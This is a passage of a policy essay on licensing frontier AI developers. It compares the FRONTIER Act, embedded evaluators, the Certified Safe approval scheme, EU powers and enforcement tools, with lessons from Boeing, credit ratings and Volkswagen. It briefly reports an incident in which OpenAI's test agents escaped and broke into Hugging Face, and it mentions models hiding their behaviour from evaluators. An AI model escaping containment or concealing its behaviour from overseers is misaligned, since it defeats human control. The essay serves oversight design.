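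The voluntary White House accord, as quoted by CNBC, encourages companies to "partner with an independent external auditor or evaluator". Anthropic and OpenAI have chosen their own evaluators. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI linked its four pilots to the accord. So the accord may have had some effect, though Altman promised embedded evaluators 17 days before the companies signed it.

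A state can also get evidence through the courts. In November, California sued OpenAI. The state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, said the Hugging Face break-in was one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". OpenAI can contest that figure, but a lawsuit lets the state demand internal documents and question executives under oath, which an invited evaluator cannot do.

California's legislators have considered two schemes for organising private assessors, but no assessor has yet worked under either. AB 1405, as drafted in 2025, would have AI auditors enrol on a state register, where the public could report misconduct. The first version of SB 813 would have had the attorney general approve private bodies to certify developers, and would have given certified developers some protection in lawsuits over harm their models caused.

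The July version of the FRONTIER Act would have barred states from imposing new requirements on frontier audits and verification. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan said this clause was aimed at laws including Illinois's SB 315.

### Boeing and the 737 MAX

Two disasters in other industries show how private examiners can fail. The FAA, the US aviation regulator, has long let aircraft makers do some of its certification work. About 1,500 Boeing employees checked designs for the FAA while on Boeing's payroll, and an FAA office of about 45 people oversaw them.

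When Boeing developed the 737 MAX, it added software that could push the plane's nose down if a single sensor showed that the nose was too high. Late in development, Boeing gave the software much more power over the plane. The company later admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA about the software, and as a result the manuals for airline pilots didn't mention it. Faulty sensor readings triggered the software on two flights, in October 2018 and March 2019, and both planes crashed, killing 346 people.

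Boeing had a strong incentive to keep the change quiet. It had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million a plane if regulators required pilots to train for the MAX in a simulator. The people checking the design depended on Boeing for their salaries and promotions. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of respondents said they had seen undue pressure.

The FAA's own staff might have caught the problem, but they relied on Boeing to tell them which changes mattered. An AI regulator would be in the same position if it learned about a developer only from the developer's own summaries.

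### Credit ratings before 2008

A credit rating is an agency's judgement of how likely a borrower is to repay. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks bundled thousands of home loans into securities and paid Moody's, Standard & Poor's or Fitch to rate them. An agency usually earned its full fee only if the bank used its rating, so a bank that disliked one agency's opinion could hire another.

The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which Congress set up, found that in 2006 Moody's gave its highest rating to about 30 mortgage securities every working day. Moody's later downgraded 83% of them. Overoptimistic models of house prices were part of the cause, but a rating agency that adopted a stricter model would have lost customers to its rivals.

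Many banks and pension funds could hold only highly rated securities, or had to set aside more money if they held lower-rated ones. Sellers therefore needed high ratings even if investors no longer believed them. Similarly, under SB 813's first draft, developers would have wanted the certificate for its legal protection, whether or not certification made their models safer.

### Choosing and paying the examiner

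Boeing's examiners worked for the company, and the regulator knew too little to notice what they missed. The rating agencies were separate firms, but they needed the companies they examined to hire them again. The current proposals address Boeing's problem better than the rating agencies'.

| | FRONTIER Act audit | FRONTIER Act IVO | METR at Anthropic | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
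| Does the developer pay? | Yes, but not according to the result | Probably; the rules would come later | No | Not for the work, though it covers computing costs |
| Can it choose a lenient examiner? | Yes | Yes, from those with a licence | Yes | Yes |
| Who else sees the findings? | The public and the regulator, through the developer | The regulator, directly | The public, with redactions | The public, with redactions, and a board committee |

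METR and Transluce refuse payment for this work. But METR's *Featured Research* acknowledges that AI companies have given METR access to models and tokens (credits for using the models). These are useful to METR mainly for studying AI, which is its purpose, and a company could withdraw them after a hostile report.

Accenture, Anthropic's other main evaluator, has a plainer conflict of interest. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay the consulting firm, which already runs a joint business group with Anthropic. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) lists independence as a requirement and rules out owning shares in the company under review. A consulting firm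 that hopes to sell more services alongside Anthropic may have as much reason as a shareholder to soften its criticism.

OpenAI's arrangement with Goodfire raises a similar doubt. Goodfire will study the inner workings of models during training, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, and Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work. He also cites a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion. Goodfire's work may well make OpenAI's models safer, but it is closer to engineering than to examining the developer.

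Fathom, a group that advocates independent verification, welcomed the FRONTIER Act as the start of a competitive market for independent verification organizations (IVOs). Competition could produce better tests if IVOs compete to find faults. But if developers choose their own IVO, IVOs may compete to be easy to work with. Suppose there are four IVOs, and each has an independent 20% chance of passing a developer that ought to fail. A developer that can learn how all four would judge it before hiring one has a 59% chance of finding one that will pass it. If the regulator assigns an IVO at random, the chance is 20%.

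An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat supports assigning examiners this way. Industrial plants there had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. The auditors reported that about 7% of plants broke the limit on particles in smoke, when the true figure was about 59%. The economist Esther Duflo and her colleagues then assigned auditors at random to some of the plants, paid them a fixed fee from a common fund and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the limit, and the plants polluted less. Because the researchers changed several things at once, nobody can tell which mattered most. An IVO's work would also be harder to recheck than these auditors' readings, because judging a safety case is much harder than measuring smoke.

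The FRONTIER Act could adopt the same system with few changes. The bill would already charge large developers a fee to cover registration, and a similar fee could pay for IVOs. The Under Secretary could assign each developer an IVO for a fixed term, and the developer could replace it only with the Under Secretary's consent. The bill would also let the Under Secretary order an extra assessment to check an IVO's findings, and that assessment could serve as the recheck.

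The bill would take away another safeguard, the ability of injured people to sue a careless examiner over a catastrophe. It would protect licensed IVOs from such lawsuits unless wilful misconduct by the IVO had caused death or serious injury. The protection has a reasonable purpose. Without it, a single claim could bankrupt a small non-profit, and few would apply for a licence. But it would leave the threat of losing its licence as an IVO's main reason to be careful.

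### Too few examiners

The threat of revoking an examiner's licence is credible only if another examiner can take over. In 2005 US prosecutors agreed not to prosecute the accounting firm KPMG over illegal tax shelters if it met certain conditions, partly because a conviction might have left the country's biggest companies with only three large auditors to choose from. CNBC describes the evaluators that Anthropic and OpenAI rely on as "a handful" of small groups, and METR works inside both companies. If METR lost a future licence, both developers might need a new examiner at the same time.

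The teams are tiny compared with what they examine. Jacob Krell, who works for a security firm, said in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab". He said large banks have rotating teams of resident examiners and decades of established procedure. The FAA's 45 people were too few to oversee Boeing. If five developers each needed a team of that size, they would need 225 examiners in total. Tom's Guide quotes a documentary film's estimate that fewer than 200 people focus on AI safety. That figure is rough and probably too low, but most of the qualified people already work for the developers or for the groups that now examine them.

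Funding is part of the problem, though less for METR than for others. METR reports on its website that it raised about $71 million in commitments in six months. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in AI safety over five years, so the examiner with the closest commercial ties may also be able to hire the most people. An examiner also has to protect what it learns. METR disclosed two attacks on its systems this year, including the theft of a key for using public models, though it believes the attackers got no sensitive information.

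Requiring examiners to be strictly independent would worsen the shortage of them. Apollo has written research papers with OpenAI, and METR depends on companies for access to models, yet these are among the few groups that know how to detect whether a model is hiding its behaviour. The regulator could license them if they disclose these ties, and bar their staff from joining a developer for a year or two after examining it. OpenAI's protocol already includes such cooling-off periods.

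The FRONTIER Act would have Congress's auditors report every year on how many IVOs exist, whether they have enough capacity and how independent they are. Until there are several IVOs, the government needs its own examiners. These examiners could take over when an IVO loses its licence, and train people who might later set up new IVOs.

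## How permission is granted, suspended and refused

An examiner's report has little effect unless someone has the power to act on it. *Certified Safe* (2024) describes a scheme for approving frontier models in unusual detail. The scheme is based mainly on how the FAA certifies aircraft designs, and would be run by a hypothetical Federal AI Administration in the US Department of Energy.

The scheme approves models, not developers. A government that wanted to license both would first examine the developer's competence and reliability, then put each large model through the scheme. It would also have to choose an agency. Smith finds no US federal agency that clearly suits the role. The Commerce Department has experience with chip export controls, while the Energy Department has the national laboratories and knows how to handle nuclear secrets. He thinks the ability to act quickly may matter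 more than either department's strengths.

### Permission to train

A developer starts by reporting how much compute it plans to use. If the figure is below 10^26 operations, the model is normally exempt, though officials could still include a smaller model whose design was new enough to worry them. For models that are not exempt, the authority appoints a board of its own inspectors and outside experts.

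The developer then applies for permission to train the model. It describes the model's design, its data and where the model will be used, and sets out a schedule with the number of operations in each stage. It also names the data centres, whose security must match the model's expected abilities. The developer's safety measures must be able to handle a model somewhat more capable than the one it expects.

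As in the test of competence, the developer must also predict the model's scores, here for several points during training and with margins of error. The rules in *Certified Safe* give developers a reason to predict honestly. A developer that overestimates the model's ability pays for security it doesn't need, but if it underestimates that ability, the board may stop the run when the results come in. The board refuses permission if it can't verify the reasoning behind the estimates.

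The authority also needs a deadline, and a rule for what happens if it misses it. In 1938, Congress gave the US drug regulator 60 days to object to a new medicine, and if it didn't object, the medicine could be sold. Congress extended the deadline to 180 days in 1962, after the thalidomide disaster. If the authority misses its deadline for a very large training run, the application should be treated as refused, because nobody can undo the theft or escape of a dangerous model. The developer could then ask a court to order a decision.

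### Permission to use and release

Inspectors compare the model's scores with the predictions while it trains. If the model matches the best existing models a third of the way through, for example, the board may pause the run.

During these months, the authority and the developer also prepare for the final decision. The authority lists its requirements, and the developer plans an experiment to test each one. The FAA's requirements are exact. For example, after take-off, a twin-engine airliner must be able to climb at a gradient of at least 1.2% from 400 feet upwards. Unusual designs get extra requirements, and the Airbus A380 had 32.

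Once training ends, the developer runs the experiments and argues that the results meet the requirements. The authority has full access to the model, including its weights. It repeats a sample of the experiments without revealing in advance which ones, and runs its own private tests. If the model passes, the authority issues a deployment card that states who may use it and how, and any other use is illegal.

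| Stage | What the authority decides | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Compute report | Whether the model needs approval | Planned operations; new design features |
| Application to train | Whether, where and how training may start | Design, predicted abilities, safety measures, site security |
| Training | Whether to continue, tighten security or pause | Scores compared with predictions |
| Certification plan | What the model must show, and how | Training results; known ways it could do harm |
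| Deployment card | Who may use the model, and for what | The developer's experiments, repeated samples, private tests |
| After release | Whether to suspend or revoke approval, or fine the developer | Incidents, inspections, new tests |

The weakest part of the plan is the list of requirements. Aircraft have to meet requirements that engineers can measure, such as climb performance, but nobody has a comparable list for AI. *Certified Safe* doesn't supply one, and it describes both writing the list and proving that a model meets it as "deep" problems, which need much more work before approval can succeed.

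The scheme covers use by a developer's staff as well as public release, but the authority approves both at the end of the process. If it approved internal use separately, it could let staff use the model on a closed network while it completed the tests for release.

### Renewal, suspension and revocation

*Certified Safe* would have the authority and the developer keep testing an approved model with the latest techniques, because better software built around a model can make it more capable without changing its weights. A developer that retrains the model would repeat some of the tests. Approval would not need regular renewal, because new models replace old ones so quickly.

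That may be enough for a model, but a developer's licence should expire. The developer's best security engineers can leave and its owners can change without any change to its models. Renewal every two years would make the developer prove again that it qualifies, without the authority first having to find a fault.

The authority also needs sanctions milder than revocation, or it may tolerate breaches because the only punishment is too severe. It could stop a model from using the internet while leaving it available for other work, or forbid new training while existing products stay on sale. It could reserve revocation for developers that lie, ignore an order or can't repair a serious weakness.

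A developer could also cheat by certifying one model and running another. From 2009 Volkswagen sold about 11 million diesel vehicles with software that recognised laboratory tests and cut emissions only during them. The company gave regulators false technical explanations until an employee told them the truth in 2015, against his supervisors' instructions. An AI company could copy a model after a supervised training run and let its engineers use the copy secretly. *Certified Safe* rates this as another deep problem and suggests hardware checks and protection for whistleblowers.

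### Emergency orders under the FRONTIER Act

The FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary of Commerce stop work that needed no permission to begin. Section 8 of the bill's July text sets out the procedure (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, *The FRONTIER Act*, 2026).

The Secretary would first make a preliminary determination that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, then issue a provisional order that could cover all or part of the model's development, release or internal use. The Secretary would normally have to warn the developer and give it a chance to fix the problem, but could skip this step if the danger was too imminent.

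A provisional order would last at most 45 days. The developer would have ten days to ask for a hearing, and the Secretary would have to decide within 30 days of the request. At the hearing, the Secretary would have to hand over the information behind the order and show that adequate evidence supported it, although the hearing officer would work for the Secretary.

To continue the restriction, the Secretary would have to issue a final order, supported by a written finding with facts and reasons, before the provisional one lapsed. A final order would last 90 days, so the two together could stop a developer for 135 days. The Secretary could renew the final order as often as necessary, for up to 90 days at a time, but only with a new finding each time.

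Courts would have little say in the first 45 days. A developer could immediately claim that the emergency power itself was unconstitutional, but it could not argue that the Secretary had got the facts wrong until there was a final order. It could then sue in the federal district court in Washington, DC, which could overturn the order if it was arbitrary or unlawful. The order would stay in force during the case unless the court suspended it.

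Breaking an order could cost $10 million per violation per day, and a person who did so wilfully could go to prison for up to ten years. An order would bind the developer's affiliates and successors, and anyone who knew about the order and helped to evade it. It would also cover modified versions of the model and later models trained in substantial part on its outputs.

None of this amounts to a licence, because a developer with careless staff and poor security could train whatever it liked until the Secretary had evidence of an imminent catastrophe. The Hugging Face break-in fell far short of the deaths or damage in the bill's definition, so the Secretary might not have been able to stop OpenAI's tests even with full knowledge of them. A licensing authority could have suspended the tests simply because the agents had escaped.

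Under the bill, large developers couldn't work on a frontier model without filing a yearly statement of who owns them and paying a fee. This looks like a licence, but the provision doesn't let officials reject a complete statement. The fine for not filing would be $10,000 a day, or $3.65 million a year, which is small for a company that has spent at least $1 billion on AI.

Section 8 would also bar federal officials, including the president, from using any other means to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk, unless another law expressly referred to the section. This would protect developers from improvised orders, but a president who faced a danger the bill hadn't foreseen would have to wait for Congress to act.

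### Europe's power to restrict models

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has had the power under the AI Act to demand documents from providers of general-purpose models and to test the models itself. It can also order a provider to obey the Act, to reduce a serious risk, or to restrict a model, withdraw it from the market or recall it. Before giving such an order, the Commission may hold talks with the provider and make any promises the provider offers legally binding.

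The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of $40 billion could therefore pay up to $1.2 billion, the same amount it would owe for defying an American emergency order for 120 days. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

The Commission's power is broader than the one in the FRONTIER Act because it covers ordinary breaches as well as emergencies. But the AI Act excludes research and testing before a model reaches the market, so the Commission would have trouble stopping a training run in California for a model not yet offered in Europe.

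### What existing American statutes allow

The Institute for Law & AI's *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models* concludes that a president would almost certainly need Congress to pass a new law to set up a complete licensing scheme, but that several existing statutes might support parts of one.

The most useful law is the Defense Production Act, which dates from the Korean War and lets the president direct industry for national defence. President Biden used it in 2023 to make developers report on large training runs, the security of their model weights and their safety tests. President Trump revoked that order in January 2025. In theory, a president could also use the Act to reserve scarce chips for companies that met safety conditions. This would amount to a partial licence, but no president has used the power to allocate goods since the end of the Cold War. A court might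 well rule that such a general law doesn't authorise such a large scheme, as the Supreme Court did in 2022 when it rejected a federal plan to move power stations away from coal.

Another part of the Act, which may be more practical, lets the president approve voluntary agreements between companies and protects the companies from antitrust suits for carrying them out. The leading developers could use it to agree on a slower pace without risking prosecution as a cartel. Most of the Act's powers lapse unless Congress renews them, but this one is permanent.

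Export law already requires licences for some technology, and it can treat showing a controlled file to a foreign colleague in California as an export. But it generally doesn't cover software published for anyone to use, so it can't easily stop a developer from publishing a model's weights. A rule of January 2025 would have required licences to export the weights of the largest closed models. Two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule.

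### Constitutional limits

Congress can regulate interstate business, so its power to license commercial developers is fairly secure. The harder constitutional questions concern free speech.

American courts are especially suspicious of laws that require permission to speak. Developers could argue that a model is a form of expression, since it consists of code and data and produces text. In 2000 a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code, because programmers use it to exchange ideas. But another appeals court ruled in 2001 that Congress could stop a website from posting a program that unlocked DVDs, because the law targeted what the program did, not what it expressed. In 2025 a federal judge in Florida said she was not yet prepared to treat a chatbot's output as speech.

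These cases suggest that the answer depends on what the licence covers. Running 100,000 chips for four months looks more like operating a factory than publishing a book, so a rule about training has the best chance of surviving a court challenge. A rule about publishing weights is a harder case, because people don't read weights as they read source code, but researchers do study and share them. A rule that stopped scientists from publishing a training method would be hardest to defend. In 1979 a judge did block a magazine article about how the hydrogen bomb works, but the government dropped the case after others published similar information.

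If a court decided that a licence restricted speech, the licensing procedure would matter a great deal. In a 1965 case about film censorship, the Supreme Court required the censor to decide quickly and carry the burden of proof, with prompt review by a judge. *Certified Safe* puts that burden on the developer, while the FRONTIER Act puts it on the government but delays most court review for up to 45 days. A licensing law would be legally safer with fixed deadlines, an early hearing before a judge, and criteria unrelated to the opinions in a model's output.

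The Constitution also entitles a company to a fair process before the government takes away its business. But in 1981 the Supreme Court upheld a law that let inspectors close dangerous coal mines immediately, with a hearing afterwards. The same reasoning could justify emergency orders against AI developers, as long as the hearing came soon.

### Enforcing a refusal

A refusal is useful only if the authority can tell when a developer ignores it. Most of the tools for detecting this are missing or unfinished.

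| Tool | Position in December 2026 | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Reports by cloud companies | Proposed in the US in 2024, but not completed before Biden left office | Misses companies that own their chips |
| Chip export controls | In force | Don't apply to developers at home |
| Location checks on chips | Nvidia has built optional software | Owners can choose not to use it |
| Expiring licences in chips | Designs and early prototypes | Don't cover chips already sold |
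| Inspection | Invited evaluators in the US; testing powers in the EU | No general US right to enter |
| Agreement between states | No treaty limits training runs | Needs China as well as the US |

*Certified Safe* calls secret training a "shallow" problem that governments can readily solve, because few data centres are big enough for it. The paper relied partly on Biden's order, which required the owners of these data centres to report them. That requirement no longer applies, so Congress would have to restore it. A new law should cover companies that use their own chips, such as Google and Meta, as well as those that rent chips out. Cloud companies would also have to check who their customers were, or a developer could hide a training run by splitting it between two suppliers.

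The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since 2022, though it has changed the rules often. In December 2025, President Trump said he would let Nvidia sell its H200 chip there. Smuggling also weakens the controls. The same month, US prosecutors described a network that had exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips. At $30,000 each, that is about 5,300 chips. Even if each performed 10^15 operations a second, which is a generous estimate, together they would take about six years to perform 10^27 operations, but only seven months to perform 10^26. Export controls are therefore much better at preventing the largest training runs than those just above the licensing line.

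An expiring licence would be enforced by the chip itself, which would run at full speed only while it held a valid digital permit. The authority would renew the permit at intervals. If it refused, the developer's cluster would slow down or stop without anybody having to seize it. In 30 days, however, 100,000 chips can perform about 2.6 × 10^26 operations, so a developer could finish a large forbidden run before a monthly permit expired. A permit that expired after a set number of operations would be safer. The authority would also have to guard the keys that sign the permits, because a thief could use them to unlock every chip, and a hostile government could use them to switch off a country's data centres.

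Inspectors could count chips, read electricity meters and compare the computing logs with the training schedule. They could do this abroad only if other governments agreed, whether or not those governments were also partners in a joint AI project. Without an agreement, a developer that lost its American licence might rent chips in a country that doesn't require one.

### Weights the developer already holds

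A developer that loses its permission still has its models, and neither the FRONTIER Act nor the design in *Certified Safe* explains what should happen to the weights. Leaving them with the developer could be dangerous, because a company that has lost its main business may soon lose its security staff too.

When an American nuclear reactor closes for good, its owner may no longer run it but is still licensed to possess the fuel and must keep guarding it. An AI authority could similarly forbid a developer to run a model but require the developer to keep the weights secure. The developer could encrypt the weights and split the key with the authority, so that neither could use the model alone.

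Sometimes the authority may want the weights destroyed, which has a precedent in consumer law. In 2021 the Federal Trade Commission made the photo company Everalbum delete algorithms it had developed from users' pictures without proper consent. But an inspector can't prove that no copy survives on a forgotten drive or a partner's cloud. Deletion would also destroy evidence that investigators might need, so the authority should secure a copy until the case is over.

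Seizing weights could be expensive, because the Constitution requires the government to pay for private property it takes. A ban on using the weights would carry less legal risk. In 1979 the Supreme Court held that Congress did not have to compensate people when it banned them from selling eagle feathers they already owned. A developer that had spent $1 billion on a model would still have a reason to test that precedent in court. The authority could reduce the risk by making the original licence conditional on secure storage and eventual deletion of the weights.

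### The argument that licensing cannot work

Two Princeton computer scientists, Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, think enforcement will fail however well officials design it. In *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks* (AI as Normal Technology), they point out that a malicious developer can ignore the law. Governments could look for unlicensed training in data centres, but training any given kind of model keeps getting cheaper, so they would have to search smaller and smaller computers. That would require more surveillance and more help from other countries.

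They give two examples. Training a program to recognise images at a fixed level of accuracy took 44 times less computation in 2019 than in 2012. Falcon, one of the best open language models when they wrote, took two months to train on 384 chips, and they estimate that the training cost less than $1 million.

Both examples fall far below the models that the main proposals would license. Falcon had 40 billion parameters and trained on about a trillion tokens, which by the usual formula took 2.4 × 10^23 operations, about 1/400 of the American threshold. Kapoor and Narayanan accept that licensing only the most powerful models may be more feasible. They say it would still require extraordinary government powers unless every capable developer complied, and would gain a few years at most.

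The first part of that objection is weak for the few largest training runs. Hiding 100,000 chips and the electricity they need would be very hard, and governments already inspect banks and power stations without extraordinary powers. An American authority could probably stop such a run in the United States, but no domestic licensing system would let it stop one in China.

The objection is much stronger against later imitators. *Certified Safe* cites estimates that better algorithms halve the compute needed for a given ability every eight months, while the computing power a dollar buys doubles every two years. Together, these trends would halve the cost of training every six months. A model that costs $1 billion to train today would cost about $30 million in two and a half years and $1 million in five. Those estimates come from older models and may not hold, but even at half that speed, the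 cost would reach $1 million within ten years. By then, far too many people could afford the training run for an authority to license them all.

Many imitators won't have to wait even that long, because open-weight models follow closed ones within months and an American licence can't stop foreign developers from publishing them.

But a licence has purposes other than keeping abilities scarce. The first developer to reach a new level of ability has to handle a system that nobody has used before, and may lose control of it during training or internal use. The damage wouldn't be undone by later developers being able to build similar systems cheaply. A licence for the largest runs can make the first developer more careful and give hospitals and software companies some time to prepare before imitators arrive. Governments will have to rely more on checks at DNA suppliers, better computer security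 and ordinary criminal law to deal with the imitators.

Kapoor and Narayanan also think that licensing could add to the danger as well as help incumbents. If thousands of products use one company's model, a flaw in it affects them all. If many employers use the same model to sort applications, it may reject the same person everywhere. These are good reasons for an authority to license several developers, but they don't show that it should abandon licensing.

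### Standards in place of licences

Tom Wheeler's experience chairing the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which oversees more than three million licences to use the airwaves, left him sceptical of licensing AI. In Brookings' *Licensing AI is not the answer—but it contains the answers* (2024), he writes that broadcast licences were supposed to promote competition, fairness and a diversity of voices, but that the industry gradually got those duties weakened or removed, and the licences came to protect their holders from competitors.

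He also doubts that a licence requirement would stop unlicensed developers. While he was at the FCC, its staff shut down a pirate station that consisted of a laptop and a cheap transmitter in a Brooklyn attic. He expects pirate AI to be just as easy to set up, because anyone can download an open model and alter it.

Wheeler wants a new federal agency to set standards of behaviour for all AI providers, large or small. The standards would cover a product's effects and leave its design to the provider. He compares them with building codes and with the FCC's rules for Tickle Me Elmo, a talking toy that gave off a weak radio signal. The maker could design the toy freely as long as the signal stayed within the limits.

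Wheeler's standards would cover the small developers and everyday harms, such as fraud and discrimination, that a licence for frontier models leaves out. His history of broadcasting also gives good reason to expect that companies will try to weaken the conditions of any licence. But the FCC had to turn some applicants away because the airwaves have room for a limited number of stations, whereas an AI authority could license every developer that qualified.

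The toy is also an awkward example for him, because its maker had to show that it met the limits before selling it, which is a simple form of advance approval. Judging a product by its effects works well when someone can measure them safely beforehand, or when the first failure is small enough to correct. Neither is true of the largest training runs, so a government would need both Wheeler's standards for the whole industry and a licence for the few developers at the frontier, though the same agency could run both.
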